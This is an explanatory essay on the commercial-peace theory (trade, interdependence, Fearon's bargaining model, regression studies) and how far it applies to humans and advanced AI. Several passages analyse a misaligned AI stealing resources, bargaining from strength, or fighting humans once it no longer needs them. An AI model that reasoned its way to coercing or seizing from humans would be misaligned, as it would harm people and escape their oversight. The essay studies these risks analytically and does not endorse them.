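# Does mutual dependence keep the peace? Research on trade and war applied to humans and AI

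## Trade as a cause of peace, and the extension of the idea to AI

The commercial peace is the claim that trade and investment between countries make war between them less likely. It is one of the oldest ideas in the study of international relations, and scholars still disagree about how far it is true. Some writers on artificial intelligence now make a similar claim, that humans and advanced AI systems will stay on good terms because each will need the other.

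Two imaginary countries can illustrate the reasoning. One grows more wheat than it needs, and its neighbour builds more tractors than it needs. Each buys from the other, which leaves both 5 billion dollars a year better off. They also quarrel over a border valley worth 2 billion dollars a year to whoever holds it. If war ends the trade for good, even a quick and bloodless victory leaves the winner 3 billion dollars a year poorer. Both governments therefore have a reason to settle the quarrel, or at least leave it alone, whatever they think of each other. The claim is only that trade makes war less likely, since a government may care more about the valley than about money, or may expect the trade to resume after the fighting stops.

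### From Montesquieu to the modern claim

In Book Twenty of *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), the French political philosopher Montesquieu gave two reasons why commerce favours peace. Trade lets peoples get to know one another's customs, which makes them less ferocious. It also makes two nations "reciprocally dependent", since one has an interest in buying and the other in selling. Montesquieu did not think this dependence would make individuals generous. He wrote that in countries where people live by the spirit of commerce alone, they do even the smallest acts of humanity for money.

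Immanuel Kant took up the argument from self-interest in 1795, in the *First Supplement* to *Perpetual Peace*. He thought that the spirit of commerce would sooner or later prevail in every state, and that governments, because they depend on money, would find themselves promoting peace "without any moral urge". Slightly earlier in the text, when discussing constitutions, he claimed that even "a race of devils" could organise a state if they were intelligent. In both passages, Kant argues that a good enough arrangement of interests can achieve what would otherwise require good character. He thought the tendency toward peace was too uncertain to predict the future from, but strong enough to make working for peace a duty.

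The British politician Richard Cobden was far less guarded. In a speech in Manchester on January 15, 1846, during his campaign against tariffs on imported grain, he compared free trade to gravitation, a force "drawing men together" across race, creed and language. He expected the desire for large empires, "gigantic armies and great navies" to die away, though he acknowledged that this might take a thousand years. The Liberty Fund publishes the speech as *Richard Cobden's "I have a dream" speech*.

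Norman Angell made a less idealistic version of the case shortly before the First World War. Scholars have since tested the idea by asking whether pairs of countries that trade more fight less often, other things being equal. In *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War* (2026), an article for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Philip Luck and Christopher Meissner report that doubling the trade between two countries cuts their probability of armed conflict by roughly 30 percent. The estimate comes from a paper that Meissner wrote with three other economists. Other researchers have found much weaker support for the idea that trade promotes peace. Even if the estimate is right, a 30 percent reduction in risk falls far short of the end to armies that Cobden envisioned.

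### Dependence, and how much of it lasts

The political scientist David Baldwin (1980), in *Interdependence and power*, complained that scholars confused two ordinary meanings of "dependence". In one, a thing depends on whatever affects it, as a harvest depends on the weather. In the other, a party depends on whatever it would be worse off without, so its dependence on a relationship is what it would lose if the relationship ended. Baldwin showed that writers on world affairs had long used the second meaning, citing a seventeenth-century reference to England's reliance on foreign countries for hemp.

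The economist Albert Hirschman had already tied this meaning to trade in 1945, in a passage that Baldwin quotes. Hirschman wrote that a country's total gain from trade is another name for how much poorer it would be if the trade stopped. In the wheat and tractor example, each country gains 5 billion dollars a year from the exchange, so each depends on it to that extent.

So a party can depend heavily on a relationship it dislikes. In *Power and interdependence*, first published in 1977, the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye (2012) did not limit the word "interdependence" to relationships that benefit both sides. They gave the nuclear stand-off between the United States and the Soviet Union as a counterexample. Baldwin thought they had misread the older usage, in which the "benefit" of a relationship meant only that the likely alternative was worse. On either account, two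 parties can depend on each other whether or not the terms between them are good. Keohane and Nye also warned that governments fight over their shares of a gain even when both profit enormously.

Their more useful contribution here is a distinction between two kinds of exposure. (Baldwin points out that Kenneth Waltz had drawn it in 1970.) Sensitivity is the loss a party suffers before it changes its behavior. Vulnerability is the loss that remains after the party has found the best available substitutes.

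Suppose two countries buy natural gas from the same supplier, and the supplier cuts both off on the same day. Factories close, and each country loses 100 million dollars in the first month, so their sensitivity to the cutoff is the same. The first country then ships in gas from somewhere else, which costs it an extra 5 million dollars a month. The second has no port and no other pipeline, so it keeps losing 100 million dollars a month. After a year the first country has lost 155 million dollars and the second 1.2 billion. A country's vulnerability is the loss that continues after it has adjusted as well as it can, which here is 5 million dollars a month for the first country and 100 million for the second.

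Trade statistics can therefore mislead. Keohane and Nye noted that the United States imported about 85 percent of its bauxite, the ore used to make aluminium. A cut-off would have hurt at first, but whether the exporters had any lasting power over the United States depended on how much time and money a substitute would take. AI systems' reliance on humans today for things such as electricity, chips and repairs is likewise a sensitivity. How long humans stay necessary depends on how much time and money it would take to get those things another way, and that amount may fall quickly.

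Two parties rarely depend on each other equally. Their interdependence is asymmetric when both would lose from a break but one would lose much more. Keohane and Nye illustrate this with the grain that the United States sold to the Soviet Union between 1972 and 1975. The trade affected both countries, and American grain prices rose sharply when the Soviets started buying. But if the sales had stopped, the Americans could have stored the grain, sold it for less at home or sent more food aid abroad, while the basic Soviet alternative was to slaughter livestock and eat less meat.

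Differences like this can give one side leverage, the ability to change another party's behaviour by withholding something it needs or by harming it. Luck and Meissner, who otherwise defend the commercial peace, accept that trade can give a country leverage, and cite Europe's reliance on Russian gas before February 2022 as an example. A supplier loses the first kind of leverage as its customer finds substitutes. The second kind does not depend on the other party's needs, so a country with nothing to sell may still have it through its army.

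### How the idea reached AI

Most technical work on the danger from advanced AI is about alignment, the degree to which an AI system's goals match what humans want. The common fear is that a misaligned system far more capable than humans would take whatever it had a use for. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee alignment, so an argument for peace that does not depend on it is appealing. In Kant's argument, governments keep the peace without any moral motive, and perhaps AI systems could too.

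The idea came into discussions of AI by several routes, one of which was a general claim about powerful agents. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that when several powerful agents have conflicting goals, they overwhelmingly settle into mutual benefit, avoidance of conflict or indifference. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, a system as capable as humans at any task.) The post is partly a reply to a parable in *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book. In the parable, sparrows decide to raise an owl chick as their servant, and the book implies that this will end badly for them. The post's claim doesn't cover this situation, because it is about agents that are all powerful and only the owl would be.

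Henry Thompson's *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025) addresses the inequality directly, using economics to analyze a superintelligent system that gives no weight to human welfare. Suppose the system wants zinc to make paperclips, and can either buy it from the humans who own it or steal it. Its best outcome is theft without punishment, its worst is theft with punishment, and trade lies in between. It will therefore trade if it expects humans to punish theft, and humans will punish theft only if doing so harms them less than losing the zinc.

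Thompson then weakens the human position step by step:

- Humans cannot punish the system, but they can flee to a rival one. A system that takes too much drives away the people whose output it wants.
- Humans have nowhere to flee. A patient system still takes only part of what they make, for the same reason that a secure autocrat does not ruin the taxpayers.
- The system has no long-term stake in humanity. Humans can still threaten to produce no more than they need to survive, which gives the system a reason to pay in advance for goods that do not exist yet.

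Human welfare falls at each step, and Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires both a short-sighted system and humans who can neither punish it nor escape. This is a pure commercial-peace argument because it relies only on exchange and self-interest. In the opening case, humans get their leverage from the ability to punish. In the three weaker cases, the system holds back only because it wants what humans will produce later, so it would lose that reason if it could produce the same things more efficiently without them.

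Other writers start from biology, where "mutualism" means a relationship between two species that benefits both. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) proposes replacing obedience with "conditional mutualism" as the model for relations with AI. Humans would rely on AI for things like prediction and coordination, and AI would rely on humans and their institutions for data and energy. The paper considers what conditions would make this cooperation stable, rather than assuming that it will be.

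Aydin Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, doubts that need alone will be enough once AI is far more capable than humans, and supports the doubt with a bargaining model. Mohseni also sorts out the different things that people hope for, and who has argued for each:

- Humans stay needed, as the economics writer Noah Smith suggests in arguing that there may still be well-paid work for most people even if AI is better at every task, because the total amount of AI is limited.
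- AI stays subordinate, as the computer scientist Yann LeCun expects, because humans will set its goals.
- Law protects humans, as the economist Robin Hanson proposes, so that people can live on income from what they own under rules that all parties accept.
- AI cares about humans, which the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton regards as the only alternative to AI replacing them.

Only the first of these is a commercial peace in the strict sense. Subordination is a matter of control, and care for humans is a matter of alignment. Law is harder to classify, because someone has to enforce it, and the enforcer's reasons may come from one of the other three. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein combine law with exchange by proposing to give AI systems the right to own property and make contracts. Smith's claim is more modest than many readers thought. In *Plentiful,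 high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, reposted on his blog Noahpinion in 2026, he explains that he called such a future possible but never promised it.

It is also unclear who the other party would be. It could be AI systems with goals of their own. Mohseni uses "goals" only to summarise what systems reliably do, which need not imply any view about their inner lives. But AI could also remain a tool, in which case the other party is whoever controls it, perhaps a company or a government, and the question becomes how much those people need everyone else. Jan Kulveit and coauthors, whom Mohseni cites, argue that states and economies have served human interests partly because they depended on human labour and thought. A government that can replace its workers and soldiers with machines has less to lose from treating its population badly, even if the machines do exactly what it tells them.

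The history of trade between states is evidence about AI only where the same mechanism is at work. In the wheat and tractor example, the mechanism was that war would destroy income both governments wanted to keep. An AI system that depends on power stations staffed by humans is in a similar position, but if it could staff them with robots, estimates drawn from pairs of countries would give no reason to expect restraint from it. Other mechanisms that scholars have proposed may not carry over even while AI still needs humans. For example, exporters who would lose money in a war can press their government to avoid one, but that requires a government that answers to exporters, and it is unclear what would play that part among AI systems. Investors who pull their money out during a crisis can show a rival government that a threat is serious, which helps the two sides reach a deal before fighting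 starts. That could work between humans and AI only if the AI side also had something to lose when investors pulled out.

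## How trade changes the choice between war and settlement

The two governments in the wheat and tractor example could only fight over the valley or leave it alone. Real governments can also split a valley, share its income or swap it for something else. Almost any war is worse for both sides than some deal they could have made beforehand, even if they do not trade. So if trade prevents wars, it must change which deals they will accept, or remove whatever stops them from reaching a deal.

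### The bargaining model of war

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why governments fight wars they know will destroy lives and property. However a war ends, both sides would have been better off agreeing to that outcome without fighting. To explain a war, we therefore have to identify what prevented such an agreement.

Suppose A and B are quarrelling over something worth 100. Each would win a war with probability one half, the winner would take everything, and each side would lose 10 in the fighting. Each can therefore expect 50 minus 10, or 40, from a war. A will refuse any offer below 40, and B will refuse any deal that gives A more than 60, because B would then get less than 40. Both sides would rather accept any split between those two points than fight. Those splits are the bargaining range.

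The range is 20 wide, which is the two sides' combined cost of war. In general, if A would win with a probability of *p* percent, and war would cost A and B the amounts *a* and *b*, the range runs from *p* − *a* to *p* + *b*. The odds of victory determine where the range lies, and the costs of war determine how wide it is.

Fearon needed three assumptions for this result:

- There is some true probability that each side would win, even if the two sides estimate it differently.
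- Leaders do not enjoy gambling, so they like a certain half at least as much as a coin toss for everything.
- The sides can divide what they are quarrelling over, or make up the difference with money or concessions elsewhere.

Fearon thought the last of these was usually true in principle, and pointed out that the United States had bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. In practice, governments can find it hard to create a compromise. The Franco-Prussian war grew out of a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne, and presumably nobody proposed dividing the reign between the candidates.

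Fearon gave two main reasons why governments fail to reach a deal even though a range of acceptable deals nearly always exists. One is the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later be able to break it and gain by doing so. The other is that each side knows things about its own strength and determination that its rival does not, and has a reason to lie about them. A government may get a better deal by claiming it will fight to the last soldier, so its rival learns little from the claim.

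The 1904 war between Russia and Japan shows how this can happen. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, and most European observers agreed. The Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and knew more about how far its own army had improved. Russia refused to make real concessions because it thought Japan would not dare to attack. Japan could hardly correct this mistake by revealing what it knew, because Russia could then have prepared.

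### What lost trade does to the range

The opportunity cost of a choice is the value of what one gives up by making it. In *Conflict and Trade*, Polachek (1980) applied this idea to war in an economic model, arguing that dependence between two trading partners reduces conflict by raising its cost. In *How trade affects international interactions*, Polachek (2007) explains that if the attacked country retaliates by cutting off trade, the attacker loses its gains from that trade, and this loss is part of the cost of attacking.

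Lost trade can be a large part of the cost of a war. Thoenig (2024), in *Trade in the shadow of war*, knew of only one attempt to measure it, by the economists Reuven Glick and Alan Taylor. They estimated that the Second World War cost the countries that fought in it a permanent annual loss of 6.6 percent of national income. Lost trade came to 2.5 percent, a substantial addition even for a very destructive war.

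However, only the trade that a war would end counts as a cost of war. Glick and Taylor found that trade between enemies fell by 85 percent in the wars between 1870 and 1997, and took about ten years to recover. Thoenig and two coauthors, who studied the years after 1950 and included smaller clashes, found a fall of only about 38 percent. Russia and Ukraine kept trading after their conflict began in 2014. Russia's share of Ukraine's exports fell from 25.7 percent in 2012 to 9.9 percent in 2016, but Russia was still Ukraine's largest trading partner.

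Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2025), in *Interstate Conflict and International Trade*, review a model in which trade between two rivals widens their bargaining range, while trade with other countries narrows it. A country with many other suppliers and customers loses less by breaking with any one of them, so the effect of trade depends on a country's vulnerability rather than on how much it trades.

Suppose a war would also cost each side 10 in lost trade. Each now expects only 30 from fighting, so A could get anything from 30 to 70 in a settlement. The range is twice as wide, and either side could end up with a better or worse deal than before.

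Suppose instead that A would lose no trade and B would lose 20. A still expects 40 from fighting, but B expects only 20. The range now runs from 40 to 80.

| Trade lost in a war | What A expects from war | What B expects from war | A's share in deals both prefer to war | Middle of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 | 40 to 60 | 50 |
| A loses 10, B loses 10 | 30 | 30 | 30 to 70 | 50 |
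| A loses 0, B loses 20 | 40 | 20 | 40 to 80 | 60 |

The range is equally wide in the last two rows because a war would destroy trade worth 20 in both. But in the last row, trade widens the range only above 60, where B does worse than it could have done without trade. A will still refuse anything below 40.

The model does not determine which deal within the range the two sides will choose, because that depends on how they bargain. In one version that Fearon considered, A can take what it wants and leave B to accept it or fight. A then takes 60 if there is no trade, and 80 if B alone depends on trade. If B can make a final offer instead, A gets 40 in both cases. B's dependence can therefore reduce B's share of the disputed 100 by up to 20, and can never increase it.

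B may still be better off for having traded. If A takes 80, B keeps 20 of the disputed amount plus 20 from trade. That makes 40, the same as B would have had from an equally hard bargain without trade, so A has captured all of B's gains from trade. If they settle in the middle of the range, B gets 40 plus 20 from trade, or 60, compared with 50 for settling in the middle without trade. B can end up worse off than if it had never traded, but only if trading has changed B itself, for instance because its own farms closed while it was buying cheap foreign grain.

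One-sided dependence does not make war more likely in this model. If both sides know the odds of winning and the losses war would bring, they settle in all three cases. *Economic Dependence, Political Leverage, and War* (Benson, Smith and Dong, 2024) reaches the same conclusion with a more elaborate model, in which two states bargain repeatedly and would have to pay to adjust if their trade ended. More dependent states concede more, but peace holds as long as neither side expects dependence to change. Thoenig's simulations of real pairs of countries give similar results. The chance of war is usually tiny, but avoiding war can require large concessions.

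When only the weaker party would lose trade in a war, peace depends on its ability to make concessions. Suppose A holds 35 of the 100 in dispute, and B's constitution forbids it to give up any more. If each side would lose 10 in trade, A expects only 30 from fighting, so its own losses deter it from attacking. If only B would lose trade, A expects 40 and will attack, because B can't hand over the 5 or more needed to prevent war. This may partly explain why, in the model in *Size Asymmetry, Trade, and Militarized Conflict* (Hegre, 2004), trade reduces the incentives for conflict most clearly between countries of roughly similar size.

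The examples so far have assumed even odds of victory. If A is much stronger, B's dependence hardly matters, but A's matters a great deal. Suppose A has a 95 percent chance of winning and would lose only 1 by fighting. A expects 94 from a war, so B can keep at most 6 in a settlement, however much B would lose by fighting. If a war would also destroy trade worth 20 to A, A expects 74, and B could keep up to 26. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies the bargaining model to humans and AI systems of roughly human-level power. He leaves out much stronger systems because the stronger side's losses from conflict shrink towards zero as the gap in power grows. People do not negotiate with ants before stepping on their hills, but they would lose something by stepping on them if they needed a product that only those ants could make.

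Trade can also change the odds of winning a war. Garfinkel and Syropoulos describe a model in which trade makes both countries richer and both spend part of the gain on weapons. The smaller country gains more in proportion to its size and spends a larger share of its gains on arms, so the larger one loses relative power, sometimes so much that it would have been better off without the trade. Scholars who think governments care mainly about power have long worried about this.

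### Why the effect on the chance of war is unclear

Although governments settle in all three cases, trade can still matter when the two sides disagree about the odds, because it widens the range of deals they will accept. Suppose A and B each think they have a 65 percent chance of winning, and each would lose 10 by fighting. Each demands at least 55, so their demands add up to 110 when only 100 is available. If each would also lose 10 in trade, each will accept 45, and a deal becomes possible. A deal is equally possible if B alone would lose 20 in trade, since A still demands 55 but B will accept 35.

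In *How Could Trade Affect Conflict?*, Morrow (1999) objects to the opportunity-cost argument because governments change their demands when they see that a rival has more to lose. A government considering a dispute can see how much the two countries trade. Its own possible losses make it less willing to fight, and therefore less likely to start a dispute. But the other government is also less willing to fight, and so more likely to make concessions, which makes starting a dispute more attractive. It is impossible to tell from theory alone which effect is larger.

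*Investing in the Peace* (Gartzke, Li and Boehmer, 2001) illustrates a version of this with numbers. A and B are dividing 100 dollars and have even odds of winning a war. War would cost A 20 dollars. It would cost B anything from 0 to 40 dollars, all amounts equally likely, and only B knows the amount. A makes one offer, and B either accepts it or goes to war. In the example, A offers 30 dollars. B accepts if war would cost it 20 dollars or more and fights otherwise, so the chance of war is one half.

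They then suppose that peace brings each side another 10 dollars in trade. If A still offered 30, B would be more likely to accept. But A also knows about the trade, so it offers only 20. B accepts in the same cases as before, and the chance of war remains one half. On this reasoning, trade weakens B's position in the negotiation and does not make war less likely.

In this example, though, A is not making its best offer. Without trade, A does best to offer 40, which B will accept three times out of four. With trade, an offer of 20 is worth 60 dollars to A on average, while an offer of 40 is always accepted and leaves A with 70 dollars, including its gains from trade. So trade removes the risk of war in this example. A peaceful deal is now worth more to A, so A has more to lose from a refusal and takes fewer chances.

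The one-sided case is again just as peaceful, but B settles for less. If B gets all 20 dollars of the gains from trade, A does best to offer 30 dollars, and B always accepts. That is 10 dollars less of the disputed money than B would get if the two shared the gains equally.

More general work has also limited the objection. Schneider (2010), in *Economics and Conflict*, reports a reply by Polachek and Jun Xiang, who showed that opportunity costs can lower the chance of war even when one side lacks information about the other. William Spaniel and Iris Malone later found that this holds when a government is uncertain what a war would cost its rival, but not when it is uncertain how much there is to win. So Morrow was right that the effect has no fixed direction, but it is too pessimistic to assume that a stronger bargainer will always take the whole benefit of trade, at least when the uncertainty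 is about the rival's cost of war.

Gartzke and colleagues accept one exception. If B would lose more in a war than it could hope to win, it will accept any deal, however determined it is. They expect ordinary trade to have this effect only in minor quarrels, since the losses from disrupted trade would rarely exceed what is at stake in a major one. Schneider objects that, under the simple opportunity-cost argument, war between trading partners is a mistake that sensible governments would never make, so the argument can't explain the wars that do happen.

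### Giving up trade to show resolve

Trade may also prevent some wars by helping governments judge how determined their rivals are, and so tell serious threats from bluffs. A bluffing government can copy any message that involves no sacrifice or risk, but it is less likely to copy an act that involves a lot of either. Fearon listed some common examples of such acts, including building weapons, mobilising troops and stationing soldiers abroad. Most of them, however, can start the war they are supposed to prevent.

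Morrow argued that trade gives governments more ways to send costly signals, and Gartzke and colleagues built a model of how this could work. In the model, government B can cut off trade with government A before A makes a demand. If B is ready to fight, it expects to lose the trade anyway and loses little by giving it up early, whereas if B plans to back down, it expects to keep the trade and would lose something valuable by cutting it off. A therefore takes the cutoff as a sign that B is probably willing to fight, and makes a better offer. Some governments that send this signal still end up fighting, but countries with no economic ties have fewer options between a protest and a threat of force.

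Their main historical example is the crisis over Morocco in 1911. France sent troops to Fez, Germany demanded compensation, and the talks broke down in July. French and British investors then began to withdraw money from German banks, and by September a financial crisis was threatening Germany's currency and its link to gold. France and Britain also cared about the gold standard, so they were taking a risk as well. In November Germany recognised Morocco as a French protectorate.

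Their other example fits the theory less well. In 1956, after Britain and France attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal, the United States began selling British pounds and threatened to block Britain's access to the International Monetary Fund. Britain ordered a ceasefire the next day. Gartzke and colleagues count this as a signal because the American government was endangering a monetary system it valued. But the sales put Britain in far more danger than the United States, so the episode looks at least as much like leverage.

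A signal of this kind works only if the government can interrupt the exchange and both sides lose when it does. Gartzke and colleagues illustrate why both sides must lose with a man who cuts off his own arm to show how determined he is. Everyone believes him, but he has weakened himself against an opponent who still has both arms.

Now suppose that only B depends on the trade. If A cuts it off, B learns nothing about A's resolve, because A would lose nothing by doing so even if it were bluffing. A has to show its resolve some other way, perhaps by moving troops. B can still show that it is serious by cutting off the trade, but it would lose 20 and A would lose nothing.

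An AI system that needed nothing from humans would be in A's position. It could stop working for them without showing whether it was willing to fight, and humans would have to judge its intentions from more alarming evidence. This would matter more than it does between states, because the two sides would probably know less about each other. Goldstein points out that AI capabilities are hard to measure, that nobody has fought a war against AI, and that AI systems and humans may interpret the same evidence differently. All of these make it more likely that one side will misjudge its chances. But humans can test and inspect an AI system in ways that no government can inspect a rival state. If those methods improve enough, humans may not need a costly signal to learn what an AI system intends.

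### Groups that profit from trade

The bargaining model treats each state as a single decision-maker that bears the full cost of a war. Fearon acknowledged that, in practice, the leaders who order wars may enjoy the benefits while soldiers and citizens bear the costs. Trade could also make leaders share some of the cost, because a company that sells most of its goods across the border will lose money if war breaks out, and may use its votes, donations and contacts to press for a settlement. John Oneal and Bruce Russett, whom Schneider quotes, described policymakers as afraid of the political consequences at home if the benefits of trade disappear.

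The political scientist Etel Solingen, whose work Gartzke and colleagues summarise, argued that groups favouring open economies gain power at home, cooperate with similar groups in neighbouring countries, and strengthen one another. Over time their governments come to want similar things, and the region becomes peaceful because its members have less to fight about. The bargaining model assumes that goals are fixed, so it cannot represent this change.

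But groups that profit from trade do not always favour peace. Schneider and Günther Schulze analysed a government that opens its economy while taking part in small military conflicts. In their analysis, exporters accept the conflicts as long as the gains from the opening outweigh the costs, while industries that compete with imports gain nothing from the opening and oppose the fighting. Paul Papayoanou found, and Gartzke and colleagues also report, that businesses in a country satisfied with the way things are will support only conflicts that protect their own interests. That can make it harder for the country to stand up to an ambitious rival that it trades with, and the rival can threaten to cut off the trade.

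It is hard to say from theory how strong these groups generally are. Schneider complains that most formal models leave out the companies and investors whose pressure is supposed to explain the result.

On the human side, the groups that would lose money in a break with AI include companies that sell AI services, their investors, the makers of chips and data centres, and every business that has reorganised its work around AI. It is harder to say whether the AI side would have similar groups. Some AI systems could play the role of exporters only if they had an income from humans that they could lose and some influence over whoever decided whether to fight.

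Whether some AIs would argue for peace to protect their trade with humans depends on how the AI side is organised. Goldstein considers several possibilities, including a single superintelligent system, many identical agents, and a corporation or government made up of different AI systems. A single system would contain no separate group that profits from trade. Identical copies that share one goal probably wouldn't either, even if some of them serve human customers, because those copies would have no wealth of their own to protect. Different AI systems with separate property could have conflicting interests, and those that earned their living from humans might argue for peace. Goldstein leaves competition between interest groups out of the analysis, on the grounds that people can do little to predict such groups' motives.

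If only humans have such groups, their lobbying makes a break worse for humans but not for AI, as in the last row of the table. Companies that depend on AI would press their governments to give way, while nobody on the AI side would press for restraint. This is a more severe form of Papayoanou's problem. In the bargaining model, it would leave humans with a smaller share of whatever was in dispute, but it would not cause a war.

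If AI remains a company's tool, the comparison with states is much closer. The company's executives, shareholders and employees can disagree with one another, and many of them earn their money from the public. A company that sells to millions of people has a strong reason not to turn them against it. That reason would weaken if most of its income came from a few large customers, or from other companies that also used machines to do their work.

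## What statistical studies find about trade and war

Theory alone does not settle whether trade makes war less likely, so political scientists and economists have looked for an answer in historical data. Each observation is usually one pair of countries in one year, such as India and Pakistan in 1965. A study of the whole world over a few decades can have hundreds of thousands of these. For each one, the researcher records whether the two countries clashed, how much they traded and several other facts about them. A regression then estimates how the chance of a clash changes with trade when the other facts stay the same.

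### Disputes, trade and controls

Wars are too rare to study well statistically, so most researchers count militarized disputes, which include any threat, display or use of military force by one government against another. *Trade and War, Revisited* (Ito 2025) covers the years 1976 to 2014. Of its 267,344 observations, 1,178 contained a dispute, and only 90 of those were wars, with at least 1,000 military deaths. Some disputes are trivial. For example, Peru's navy several times seized American fishing boats in waters that Peru claimed, and the standard dataset classes this as a use of force. The results are therefore mostly about threats and skirmishes, and extending them to war requires a further assumption.

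Researchers usually measure dependence as the trade between the two countries divided by GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year. They also control for things that could affect both trade and fighting, such as distance, alliances, relative military power and whether the governments are democratic. Distance matters especially because neighbours trade more than distant countries do, and they also fight more, since they have borders to quarrel over. A study that ignored distance would find that trading partners often fight and might attribute the fighting to trade.

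Russett, Oneal and Davis (1998), in *The Third Leg of the Kantian Tripod for Peace*, applied this design to the years 1950 to 1985. They looked only at neighbours and at pairs that included a major power, since most other countries have little opportunity to fight each other. They estimated that two otherwise average neighbours had a 9.3 percent risk of a dispute in a given year. The risk was 6.5 percent if the pair's trade score was higher by one standard deviation, or a little under 1 percent of GDP. The evidence for this difference was not very strong, since a result this large would occur by chance about nine times in a hundred if trade had no effect.

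Oneal and Russett (2001), in *Causes of Peace*, extended their earlier work to nearly 10,000 pairs of countries between 1885 and 1992, and looked separately at disputes in which at least one soldier died. They compared two neighbouring minor powers that traded very little with an otherwise identical pair that traded heavily. The chance of a fatal dispute was 0.86 percent a year for the first pair and 0.58 percent for the second, a reduction of 32 percent. A similar shift from autocracy towards democracy reduced it by 86 percent. Their earlier work had found that disputes of all kinds were 43 percent less likely when both economies depended on the trade. They also cite twelve tests by Scott Bennett and Allan Stam of other people's claims about democracy, trade and peace. Trade had a significant association with peace in nine of them.

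### The less dependent country sets the score

Trade between two countries can matter far more to one economy than to the other. Suppose A and B trade $20 billion a year, and A's GDP is $100 billion while B's is $2,000 billion. The trade is 20 percent of A's GDP and 1 percent of B's. Oneal and Russett use the lower figure, 1 percent, as the pair's score. They reason that either government can start a dispute alone, and that the one with less to lose is freer to do so. Researchers call this the weak-link assumption.

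If B's economy grows while the trade stays at 20, the pair's score falls to 0.1 percent when B's GDP reaches 20,000 and to 0.01 percent when it reaches 200,000. A depends on the trade as much as ever, but the pair scores almost the same as two countries that do not trade. The estimates of Russett and colleagues imply that an extra percentage point in trade's share of B's GDP would cut a 9.3 percent risk of a dispute to about 6.3 percent, while ten extra points in its share of A's GDP would leave the risk unchanged. The research most favourable to the commercial peace therefore implies that trade gives no protection once one side would lose nothing by ending it.

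That implication comes from how the researchers built the measure, and they did not test it separately. Their 1998 equation has separate terms for the more democratic and the less democratic government, but its only term for the level of trade is for the less dependent country. The equation therefore cannot show whether the other country's dependence makes disputes more likely, less likely or neither.

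The score also leaves out vulnerability, meaning how hard the trade would be to replace. An AI system that produced almost everything it needed but still relied on humans for one irreplaceable part would score close to zero, though a break with humans could cripple it. The weak-link result applies to such a system only once it no longer needs humans for anything irreplaceable.

### Barbieri's opposite result

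Barbieri (1996), in *Economic Interdependence*, studied the years 1870 to 1938 and found that more interdependence could mean more disputes. Her 14,341 observations included 270 disputes but only 14 wars, too few to conclude much about war itself.

She began with each country's trade share, the fraction of its total foreign trade that it does with one partner. Morelli and Sonno (2017), in *On Economic Interdependence and War*, set out the three measures that she built from these shares:

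- Salience is the square root of the two shares multiplied together. It is high only if the relationship matters to both countries.
- Symmetry is 1 minus the difference between the shares.
- Interdependence is salience multiplied by symmetry.

| A's trade share with B | B's trade share with A | Salience | Symmetry | Interdependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 40% | 10% | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
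| 80% | 1% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.02 |

Disputes were more common between countries with high salience or high interdependence, and less common between countries with high symmetry. But two countries that each do only 1 percent of their trade with the other also get a perfect symmetry score of 1, so some of the peace between "symmetrical" partners may just be peace between countries that have little to do with each other.

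Part of the disagreement between Barbieri and Oneal and Russett comes from how they measure dependence. Barbieri uses trade share, which is trade with a partner as a share of a country's total trade. Oneal and Russett use trade with the partner as a share of GDP, which equals the trade share multiplied by the country's total trade as a share of GDP. A nearly closed economy whose foreign trade is only 2 percent of GDP, all of it with one neighbour, has a trade share of 100 percent but a dependence of 2 percent in Oneal and Russett's sense. An open economy whose trade is 60 percent of GDP, a tenth of it with the neighbour, has a trade share of 10 percent and a dependence of 6 percent. The two measures rank these countries in opposite orders. Countries with high trade shares also tend to be less open, so Barbieri's measure may partly pick out isolated countries.

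The studies also differ in what they control for. Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2007), in *Make Trade not War?*, object that Barbieri did not control for the distance between countries. Russett and Oneal (1999), in *Assessing the Liberal Peace with Alternative Specifications*, reran their critics' tests on data from 1950 to 1992 and concluded that trade still reduced conflict.

Oneal and Russett agree with Barbieri more about unequal relationships than about trade in general. Oneal and Russett expect a trading relationship to do little to prevent conflict if one side hardly needs it, and Barbieri found fewer disputes where dependence was symmetrical. Their work gives no reason to think that one party's heavy dependence can make up for the other's lack of it.

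### Whether trade brings peace or peace brings trade

Merchants avoid places where they expect fighting, so peaceful pairs of countries would trade more than hostile ones even if trade did nothing to prevent war. A simple comparison would then make trade look like the cause of peace. *For better trade, give peace a chance* (2010), a press article, reports on work by Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny, who argue that peace helps trade flourish rather than the reverse.

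To separate the two effects, Nathaniel Beck and coauthors controlled for how many years had passed since a pair of countries' last dispute, and found that the apparent benefit of trade was no longer statistically significant. Oneal and Russett objected that trade recovers gradually after a dispute, so the number of peaceful years partly reflects trade, and controlling for it hides some of trade's effect.

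*Causes of Peace* tested whether past trade helps predict a dispute between two countries once their past disputes are taken into account. For fatal disputes, it used seven years of history and found that past trade did improve the prediction. This rules out past disputes as the full explanation, but it does not prove causation. Merchants who expect a dispute may cut their trade before it starts, just as a barometer falls before a storm without causing it.

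Another method estimates two equations together, one for the effect of trade on conflict and one for the effect of conflict on trade. In *Trade Does Promote Peace*, Hegre, Oneal and Russett (2010) argued that earlier studies of this kind had failed to find a benefit from trade because they handled size and distance badly. Large countries that are close together trade a lot and also quarrel a lot, so a model that doesn't account for this will make trade look like the cause of their quarrels. With better controls, Hegre and colleagues found that trade and conflict each reduced the other. The result held when they allowed for merchants' expectations of violence.

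All these methods depend on the researcher choosing the right controls. A more convincing test would use something that changed trade for reasons unrelated to politics. *The "Peace Dividend" of International Trade* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the falling cost of air transport, and studies its effects across the world from 1962 to 2014.

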